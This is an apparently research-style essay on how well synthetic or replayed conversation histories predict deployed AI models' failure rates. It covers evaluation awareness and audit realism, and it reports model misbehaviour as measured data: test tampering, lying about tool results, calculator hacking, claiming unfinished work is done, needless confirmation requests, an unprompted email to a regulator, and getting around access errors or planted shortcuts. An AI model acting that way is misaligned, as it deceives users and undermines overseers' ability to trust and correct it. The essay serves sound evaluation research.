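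In a set of 2,772 conversations, several models could identify replaced replies well above chance when asked, but almost none mentioned them when just told to continue. Testers therefore can't treat a model's silence as proof that it accepted the history as its own.

### Differences that may not matter

A discriminator may detect a difference that has no effect on the tested system. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that classifiers could distinguish generated images from photographs almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They then used a network trained on natural photographs to extract features from the images, so that the test would depend on visible content.

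Veyret and colleagues ran a comparable test on text. They had a model translate every conversation into polite English, which should remove most slang and typing errors, and then trained a simple classifier on word counts. The classifier still distinguished the best simulator's conversations from real ones with 96.1% accuracy. The difference therefore extends beyond surface style to what people say, though it may not affect how an assistant behaves.

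Accuracy at telling the histories apart can't establish whether the synthetic ones give a biased failure rate, because a difference biases the rate only if failures depend on it. With the checkerboard pattern, the distance between synthetic and real histories could be close to 1 while the error in the failure rate is zero.

Behavioral evidence is mixed. In Kissane and colleagues' audits, the win rate rose sevenfold, but the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests did not change significantly. This is consistent with the removed clues having had no effect on its behavior. However, with only 50 audits per condition, a change of ten percentage points could easily go undetected, and the judge still recognized most of the audits.

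As Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, scores for concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The refinement had changed the situations as well as their appearance. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behavior included emailing a regulator unprompted after it found documented wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The realistic audits never combined those two conditions. Here the features that made an audit look artificial also provoked the behavior, so it would have been a mistake to treat them as harmless.

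Testers can check whether a suspected clue affects the failure rate by changing only that clue. They can remove it from half of the synthetic histories, or add it to half of the real ones if they have permission to use them, and then run the system on the changed and unchanged halves. If the failure rates agree within a margin fixed in advance, the discriminator can ignore that clue in the next round. Otherwise, the clue belongs on the list of measured features.

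## How much of the variation that affects behavior can measured features capture?

No published study seems to have measured this for long-run states. The closest evidence comes from single questions and agent tasks, where features that describe a task predict failure better than chance but fall well short of perfect prediction. The answer depends on the behavior, the model and the product, so testers have to estimate it for their own case.

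### Dividing the variation

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a system fails when it starts from state $x$. Here $x$ includes everything the system can read, so $f$ is the same function for real and synthetic states. Let $Z$ be the features that testers measure, such as length and correction density, and let $m(z)$ be the average of $f$ over real states whose features have the value $z$. If $\bar f$ is the deployment failure rate, then

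$$f(x)-\bar f=\big(f(x)-m(Z)\big)+\big(m(Z)-\bar f\big).$$

Now square both sides and average over real states. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because among states with the same features the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathrm{Var}\big(m(Z)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid Z)\big].$$

The first part is the variation between feature values. The second is the variation among states that have identical features but different risks. The explained share is the first part divided by the total:

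$$\eta=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(m(Z)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

If measured features capture 100% of the variation that affects behavior, any two real states with the same features carry the same risk, while at 0% the average risk is the same whatever the features' values, even if they describe a history in great detail.

### An unmeasured trigger

Suppose that half of all real histories are long, and that 10% of the long ones contain a trigger that nobody measures, such as an early remark that the assistant doesn't need to ask before deleting files. The system fails 51% of the time with the trigger and 1% without it. A generator reproduces the lengths perfectly but never writes the trigger.

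| Kind of history | Real | Synthetic | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Long, no trigger | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| Long, with trigger | 5% | 0% | 51% |

The true failure rate is $0.05\times51\%+0.95\times1\%=3.5\%$, but the synthetic set gives 1%.

Long histories fail 6% of the time on average and short ones 1%, so the variance between lengths is $0.5\times0.5\times0.05^2=0.000625$. The total variance of $f$ is $0.05\times0.95\times0.5^2=0.011875$. Length therefore explains about 5% of the variance. If testers add the trigger as a feature, the explained share rises to 100%, and a synthetic set that matches deployment on both features gives the correct failure rate.

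Length has no effect of its own in this example. It explains 5% only because the trigger occurs in long histories, so a set of only short histories would also give the correct rate if 5% of them contained the trigger.

### What matching removes from the gap

To see how much of an error matching can remove, let $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$ be the shares of real and synthetic states with feature value $z$, and let $m_P(z)$ and $m_Q(z)$ be their average failure probabilities. The deployment failure rate minus the test failure rate is then

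$$\sum_z\big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)\,m_P(z)\;+\;\sum_z Q(z)\,\big(m_P(z)-m_Q(z)\big).$$

Matching the features makes $P(z)$ equal to $Q(z)$, which removes the first sum. It does not remove the differences $m_P(z)-m_Q(z)$ in the second sum, which arise because real and synthetic states with the same features differ in other ways. In the example, the lengths already match, so the first sum is zero. The whole gap comes from long histories, which contribute $0.5\times(6\%-1\%)=2.5$ points to the second sum.

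The two sums can also cancel. Suppose every synthetic history is long and 5% contain the trigger. The test then gives the correct rate, 3.5%, because the excess of long histories makes up for the shortage of triggers among them. If testers correct the lengths by making half of the histories short, without changing the trigger's frequency among the long ones, the rate falls to 2.25%, so the estimate gets worse even though the features match better.

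The explained share helps to limit the error that remains after matching. If the features match exactly, then

$$|\text{gap}|\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}\;\times\;\sqrt{\sum_x\frac{\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)^2}{P(x)}}.$$

The first factor is the typical size of the risk differences that the features miss. The second measures how much the synthetic set differs from real use, counting both measured and unmeasured properties. In the example, the factors are 0.106 and 0.236, and their product, 0.025, exactly equals the gap.

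A low explained share is therefore harmless if the synthetic set reproduces the unmeasured properties. A set of copied real histories would contain the trigger at its natural frequency, even if nobody knew about it. Properties that occur only in synthetic histories can still distort the results when the explained share is high, because the second factor is infinite for them. For example, testing software left hidden formatting tags in one experiment, and no study of real states could have revealed their effect.

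Research on domain adaptation, which asks how a predictor trained on one population performs on another, separates the same two problems. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a theorem credited to Ben-David and colleagues. It limits a predictor's error on the new population to the sum of four terms: the lowest error possible on the old population, a term that shrinks as the training data grow, the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, and the average difference between the two populations' correct answers for the same input. For failure rates, only the last two matter. They extend the earlier limit based on total variation distance to cases where real and synthetic states with the same features carry different risks:

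$$|\text{gap}|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_Z,Q_Z)\;+\;\sum_z Q(z)\,\big|m_P(z)-m_Q(z)\big|.$$

Testers can estimate the first term by comparing histories. To estimate the second, they need to know how often the system fails in real states. Without that information or a further assumption, matching features can't guarantee an accurate estimate of the failure rate.

### Separating chance from the state

Testers can't observe $f(x)$ directly, because one run yields only a success or a failure. If $Y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then

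$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathbb{E}\big[f(1-f)\big].$$

The second term is chance, meaning the variation between runs from the same state. In the trigger example it is 0.0219 out of a total of 0.0338. The other 35% comes from differences between states, so the trigger would account for only that share of the variation in single outcomes, even though it explains $f$ completely. Testers who overlooked this might keep searching for a feature that explains the rest, though none exists.

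To measure the two parts separately, testers can run the system at least twice from exact copies of each real state, including its files, memories and date. Suppose they do this with 1,000 states from the example. If every state carried the same 3.5% risk, about one state would fail both times. With the trigger present in 5% of states, about 13 would. The excess gives the variance between states:

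$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\Pr(\text{both runs fail})-\Pr(\text{one run fails})^2.$$

An estimate that rests on 13 double failures is imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 30%. Rare failures therefore require many states.

With more than two runs, testers can compare the average failure rates of different states, but those averages still contain some chance. With $T$ runs per state, the variance of the averages is too high by $\mathbb{E}[f(1-f)]/T$, which testers should subtract. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in single outcomes that comes from differences between states or tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a corrected variance to calculate it when comparing agent configurations. The same paper gives the share for an average of $n$ runs as

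$$\rho_n=\frac{n\cdot\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(n-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

With an ICC of 35%, an average of five runs reaches 73% and an average of ten reaches 84%.

With few runs per question, an ICC estimate can be much too high if it isn't corrected for chance variation in the question averages. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. On the hardest questions, the estimated ICC for GPT-4o with web search fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Chance variation would by itself produce a drop of about this size, because they use the raw variance of the question averages, though they attribute the drop to regression to the mean.

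Next, testers fit a predictor of failure to the features of some users' states and apply it to the states of other users. They compare its average squared error with that of a constant prediction:

$$\hat\eta=\frac{\text{error of the constant}-\text{error with the features}}{\text{estimated }\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

Chance adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels in the numerator. As with a discriminator, the data has to be split by person, or the predictor may learn individual users' failure rates.

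Researchers who model human choices use almost the same ratio, which they call completeness. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) defines it as a model's reduction in error over a naive baseline, divided by the largest achievable reduction. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), which introduced the idea, found that one leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, even though its predictions had a large average error. Most of that error was variation that no theory using the same information could predict. By contrast, the best model of how people perceive randomness was 24% complete.

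For AI tests, a low $\hat\eta$ may mean that the features leave out something that affects behavior or that the predictor uses them badly. The estimate is therefore best read as a lower limit on what the features could explain, apart from sampling error. Trying a more flexible predictor on the same features helps to distinguish the two explanations.

If a model labels the failures, its inconsistency adds to the chance term. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in a model judge's scores was noise between repeated judgments of the same question. These random errors make the calculation above less precise but mostly cancel out. Errors that depend on the state do not cancel out, so a judge that misses failures in very long histories, for example, would create a false link between length and success.

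For a fixed number of runs, testers usually learn more by adding states than by adding runs per state. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the standard error of an estimated average score when the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Four runs on each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10. Measuring the explained share requires at least two runs per state, so two or three runs from as many states as possible is a sensible start.

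### How well described features predict failure

Recent studies usually report how well features predict failure as AUROC rather than as the share of variation they explain. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A feature's AUROC does not translate directly into the share of variance it explains. In the trigger example, length has an AUROC of 0.69 although it explains only 5% of the variance in $f$. The trigger explains all of that variance but reaches only 0.85, because the outcome also depends on chance. A published AUROC of 0.84 could therefore mean that the features capture nearly all the variation that affects behavior or that they miss a great deal of it, depending on the highest AUROC that was possible.

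The largest of these studies is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, in which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 19 features. These include how much logical reasoning a question requires, how unusual it is and how hard it is to guess the answer. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a predictor of success on these ratings and compared it with two predictors that worked from the text of the question. These are the average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models:

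| Predictor | Random split | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 rated features | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama model reading the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The three methods perform similarly on a random split. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings do no better than guessing, which shows that training and testing on the same sources can be misleading. The described features do best there, but they also lose accuracy.

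The predictor based on the 19 features was also well calibrated. In the random split, its predicted success rates differed from the observed ones by about 1 percentage point on average. But good calibration doesn't show that the features explain a large share of the variation. A predictor that always gives a model's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated on similar questions, even though it can't tell which of them the model is more likely to get right.

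Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the remaining uncertainty in prediction to missing features and to scales that end too low for the hardest questions. Better features could reduce this uncertainty. Some also comes from lucky guesses and random variation in the model's answers, which no description of the question can remove. They add that errors in grading and in the feature ratings make the features look less predictive than they are. They did not measure how much each source contributes.

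Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give an approximate ceiling on how well coding agents' success can be predicted. They predicted success on held-out tasks using features of the problem statement, code repository, tests and correct solution. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate. The ceiling comes from a statistical model fitted to all the outcomes, including the held-out ones. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between baseline and ceiling that the features closed.

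| Benchmark | Baseline | All features | Ceiling | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 | 41% |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 30% |

These percentages are not shares of explained variance either, because differences in AUROC do not measure variance. They may also be somewhat low, because a ceiling fitted to the same outcomes it predicts is too high. Still, they suggest that even detailed features, including the correct solution, miss a substantial part of what makes a task difficult.

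Other studies used simpler descriptions and got weaker results. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. The length of the task description had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with difficulty. All the features together reached 0.399, or 0.225 on benchmarks left out of training. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the ranks would explain less than 1% of the variance using length, about 16% using all features, and about 5% on new benchmarks. The paper measured the length of task descriptions, not histories, but its results caution against assuming that an easily counted feature matters.

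Krsteski and Meyer also show that AUROC can look good even when a predictor uses no information about the tasks. When they gave every task the same difficulty, AUROC was still 0.715, because some agents succeed more often than others. Testers should therefore calculate the explained share separately for each system.

The quality of the description can matter more than the amount of text. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analyzed repeated runs of the same agents on the same tasks. In one collection of coding runs, a predictor that used the wording of the problem and the name of the repository reached an AUROC of 0.598, while the failure rate of the same task's other runs gave 0.945. In another collection, with 17 models and ten subject areas, using only the benchmark makers' labels for difficulty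 and subject area gave 0.826.

For long-run states, a judgment such as "the user has withdrawn an earlier permission" may explain more of the variation in behavior than many counts of words and turns. Testers can look for such features by reading the histories in which the system fails much more or less often than predicted. Krsteski and Meyer examined a coding task that was far harder than they had predicted from its features, and an OpenAI audit had already found that the task's instructions left out necessary information.

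### Why no single fraction exists

The share of variation that measured features explain is specific to one behavior, one system and one deployment distribution. An out-of-date address can make an assistant send a parcel to the wrong place, but it is unlikely to affect how much the assistant flatters the user. Across the same states, the number of out-of-date entries could therefore explain much of the variation in misdirected parcels and almost none of the variation in flattery.

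The effect of a feature also differs between models. In Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment, one outdated statement lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B about 4.5 times as much as that of Qwen3-14B. Because variance grows with the square of the effect, if half of all states contained such a statement, it would add about 20 times as much variance to the smaller model's failure probability as to the larger model's. Testers who dropped a feature because it hardly affected one model might need it for the next.

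The share of variation that any feature could explain also differs between models and benchmarks. In Mustahsan and colleagues' runs on GAIA's hardest questions, differences between questions made up 30% of the variation in outcomes for GPT-4o with web search and 63% for GPT-5 with web search. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, the order reversed, with 74% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-5. The samples had only 26 and 50 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Across the 17 models in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' collection, differences between combinations of model and task made up about 70% of the variation.

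Finally, the share changes as use of the product changes, so an estimate from last year's users may not hold for this year's. In the trigger example, if the trigger occurs in a fraction $q$ of long histories, length explains $q/(2-q)$ of the variance. That is 5% when $q$ is 10% and 33% when $q$ is 50%, even though the system is the same.

### Choosing features that lose less

Statisticians face a similar problem when they can simulate a process but can't calculate how probable the observed data are. In approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), they simulate data under different assumptions, keep the simulations whose summary statistics resemble those of the real data, and draw conclusions from the ones they kept. A summary is sufficient for a question if the rest of the data would add nothing to the answer.

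A summary that is sufficient for one question can be useless for another. Suppose two generators both produce an average of two corrections per session. Corrections occur independently in the first, so the number per session follows a Poisson distribution, while in the second they cluster and the number follows a geometric distribution. Within either model, the total number of corrections across sessions contains all the information about the average rate, but it can't be used to distinguish the models. The counts for individual sessions can, since 14% of sessions have no corrections under the first model and 33% under the second. If a system tends to fail after several corrections in a row, a generator that matches only the total could give the wrong failure rate.

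*Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (2011) warns that insufficient summaries lose an unknown amount of information, and that ABC can pick the wrong model even with unlimited data and computation. Measuring the same features on more histories would not solve the problem. *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (2011) notes that researchers in many fields publish summaries instead of raw data, partly for confidentiality. The same concern applies to outsiders who see only published aggregates of a product's use.

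Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, choose summaries according to the quantity they want to estimate. They prove that the best summaries are the parameters' posterior means, or their average values given the full data. Since they can't calculate these means exactly, they run an extra round of simulation to learn how the means depend on the data, then use the estimated means as summaries.

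For a failure rate, the ideal summary is $f(x)$. If $f$ has the same distribution in the real and synthetic sets, the average failure rate is also the same, however much the histories differ in other ways. Testers could follow Fearnhead and Prangle's approach by running the system from a pilot sample of real states, training a model to predict failure from the full history, and adding its predicted risk to the features they compare.

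Using predicted risk as a feature is partly circular, because testers need failure results from real states to build it. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) describes a similar difficulty in approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), where the exact probabilities of the competing models would be a sufficient summary but are impossible to calculate in the cases where people need ABC. An approximation can still help, because a developer with a pilot sample of a few hundred real states could learn which properties matter and then generate many more synthetic states. But the predicted risk covers only one behavior of one system, and it can't account for triggers missing from the pilot sample.

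### Rare triggers

If a trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of histories, the number of independent histories needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

If a trigger appears in one history out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 histories to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. With one history per person, the 300 donors to InVivoGPT would give a 3% chance of including it, and the 1,252 people in the four-country collection would give a 12% chance. If the trigger causes failure only half the time, testers who run the system once from each history need about 60,000 histories to have a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. Running the system more times from each history raises that chance only if the sample includes the trigger.

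Such triggers barely change the explained share. Suppose that measured features make a system's failure probability vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for a variance of 0.0025. A trigger that occurs in one history out of 10,000 and raises the probability from 1% to 100% adds only about 0.0001 to the variance. The measured features still explain about 96% of the total, and the average failure rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points. But a product with a million long histories would have about 100 that contain the trigger, and if the failure is deleting a customer's database, that would be certain to happen in each of them.

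If a known trigger appears in none of $n$ independent histories, then with 95% confidence it occurs in at most about $3/n$ of all such histories, or 1% when the sample is 300 people. A developer can estimate the trigger's frequency more precisely by searching millions of logs, which doesn't require running the system, and can then insert the trigger into a few hundred histories to measure how often it causes failure. Multiplying the two figures gives the rate of failures that involve the trigger, provided that the inserted version affects the system as the real one does. This works only for triggers that someone has thought to look for.

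## Do closer matches give better predictions of behavior in deployment?

Closer matches sometimes give better predictions, but the evidence is thin, and none of it comes from constructed states that cover weeks of use. In the most direct comparison, OpenAI researchers predicted how often new models would misbehave by having them answer messages from real chats. Predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and predictions from public chats two to three years old were off by a factor of 2.44. The closer match helped, but the largest errors came mainly from the software around the model. In other studies, tests on unrealistic data still ranked versions of a system in roughly the right order.

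### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with a model already in use, pick user messages at random, and delete everything after each one. An unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply. A grader model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to lying about tool results, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

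Everything before the candidate model's new reply is real, so the length, topics and corrections of the conversation don't have to be simulated. The test still differs from deployment because the conversations date from when the old model was in use and contain its replies. The software that runs the candidate also may not behave exactly like the live product.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

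Williams and colleagues compare their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The second assumes that each new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

### Predicting the direction of change

Simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new release, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehavior, it was correct for 84% of changes that large.

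Simulation's advantage over the Challenging Prompts comes partly from three of the 13 cases, which concern extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on the Challenging Prompts for this content, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. Without these three cases, simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts 7 times. For the 14 smaller changes that Williams and colleagues list, simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times.

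### Predicting the rate

To forecast a rate, the simulation must get the amount right as well as the direction. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior in each of three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where predicting half the true rate is an equally large error for rare and common behaviors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

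A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 make this easy to check. The correlation with its actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The median error is also about 1.5-fold for both. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

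| Misbehavior | GPT-5.4, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
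| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

For their formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how probable it made the observed number $K$ of bad replies among $N$:

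$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

The simulation scored better (lower) than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). Its poor predictions for false statements of fact and calculator hacking outweighed its good predictions for lying about tools.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split inherently favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is certain to be off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group. Nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group. Still, a forecast of no change can never predict an increase, and the simulation often did.

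The simulation also estimated rates better than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of the 9 categories where both were available ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this result is suggestive rather than confirmatory. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised the simulation after the release but before seeing the outcomes. However, they corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

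### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate of misbehavior when model $X$ answers conversations that began with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be its actual rate in deployment. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

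In the first ratio, the model and the software stay the same and only the beginnings of the conversations differ. In the second, the beginnings come from GPT-5.4's own users, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment (the software and tools around the model).

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the live product's, and they have since fixed that difference. The two ratios can also cancel each other out, so a forecast can be accurate even when both parts of the simulation are inaccurate.

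Matching the history in a constructed long-run state cannot correct an error in the environment. If testers reproduce a user's past perfectly but replace the product's search tool with a crude substitute, the failure rate they measure could still be many times too high or too low.

Rates also varied while a single model was in service. The median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change between successive releases, although the largest changes came with new releases. Some of the variation may reflect OpenAI's updates to the system prompt and other adjustments. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March 2026, so even a perfect forecast for those weeks could have been wrong a month later.

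### Detection and simulated tools

Models rarely classified replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of them, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py" made many of the conventional tests recognizable. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned graders or oversight in 0.08% of replayed conversations, 0.12% of real ones and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional tests.

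In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. These are easier to make convincing than the conversations in a real forecast, where the candidate model is given an older model's replies as if they were its own, so these detection rates may not apply to forecasts. Low detection rates also don't guarantee accurate forecasts, since the same method underestimated GPT-5.4's calculator hacking 21-fold.

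Coding agents are harder to simulate because they may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one.

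The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help. That rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulator had four aids:

- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 also served as the judge, so behavior is better evidence than the judge's verdicts. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues do not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behavior.

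OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better in the card's stress tests, but by very different amounts. When tasks ran into access errors and similar warnings, Sol tried to get around them 64% of the time and Astra 19%. In a set of extremely hard hacking problems with a planted shortcut, Sol attacked the shortcut 55% of the time and Astra never did. A customer cannot tell from any of these figures how often Astra will misbehave. OpenAI describes even the simulation as a signal about internal risk, because outside users' tasks differ from employees'.

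### How much does an older, public sample lose?

Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models and kinds of misbehavior stayed the same, so the increase in average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold is the best evidence that a closer match improves predictions. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the match matters, because WildChat differs from recent ChatGPT use in age, users, subjects and service.

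Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models. Predictions from WildChat were within about threefold of the actual rates on average, and 95% were within about 11-fold. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. Even a new problem, calculator hacking, showed up with the old chats. GPT-5.1 introduced this behavior, and it hacked the calculator about as often in replies to WildChat messages as in its actual deployment.

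Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, as for the other categories. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of 3.6-fold for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. It makes sense that WildChat would be weakest here, because the sampled conversations contain little of the accumulated work that an agent faces after long use. About 67% of them have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

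Predictions based on WildChat were also fairly weak at identifying which of two models would misbehave less. They were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rank correlation between predicted and actual rates across models, computed separately for each kind of misbehavior, averaged 0.57.

For a broader ranking, Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from each of 15 models made by four companies, and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, the auditing tool, and both methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is striking because WildChat prompts are ordinary requests from real people, while Petri's scenarios are synthetic and high-stakes. But neither method was checked against behavior in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly measure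 general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. If so, the agreement would not show that ordinary chats can predict rare, serious failures.

### Unrealistic customers that still ranked versions

At the bank Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a live assistant that answers Brazilian customers' questions about card deliveries. The simulated conversations came from Snowglobe, a commercial simulator that plans a range of customer problems, plays the customers and simulates the results of the assistant's tool calls. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

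The simulated conversations matched the real ones poorly. Simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. They also sent a median of six messages, compared with three in real conversations, and a quarter of the simulated conversations stopped at eight, the most that any simulated customer sent. Seven experts from the bank read 100 conversations without the tool calls and correctly identified 42 of the 50 real ones and 35 of the 50 simulated ones. Their 77% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.54, before allowing for chance.

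Even so, the simulation picked out the best and worst versions. A model checked each conversation for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a request for a replacement card or giving long-winded answers. These are the average failure rates, alongside those from a simpler simulator that the researchers built by prompting a language model directly:

| Customers | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with real customers |
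|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% | – |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% | 0.74 |
| Simpler simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% | −0.09 |

Four versions are too few to establish much. Snowglobe ordered five of the six pairs correctly, but a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. With four points, a correlation of 0.74 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about 26% of the time.

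Snowglobe was much less reliable at predicting the size of the differences. Version 2 failed 2.9 percentage points more often than version 1 with real customers, but 22.5 points more often with Snowglobe's simulated customers. The simulated customers made version 2 look considerably worse than it was, whereas those in the customer-service experiments described earlier made agents look too successful.

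The pattern of a simulator's errors can matter more than their average size. Both simulators missed the real failure rates by about 5.7 points on average, but the simpler one was close for the first three versions and missed the improvement in version 4, so it ranked the best version last. Its text did not reveal this error. When Alcobaça and colleagues embedded whole conversations and compared the averages, Snowglobe's average was closer to the real one for two versions, tied for one and farther away for one. A tester who relied on that comparison would have had little reason to prefer either simulator.

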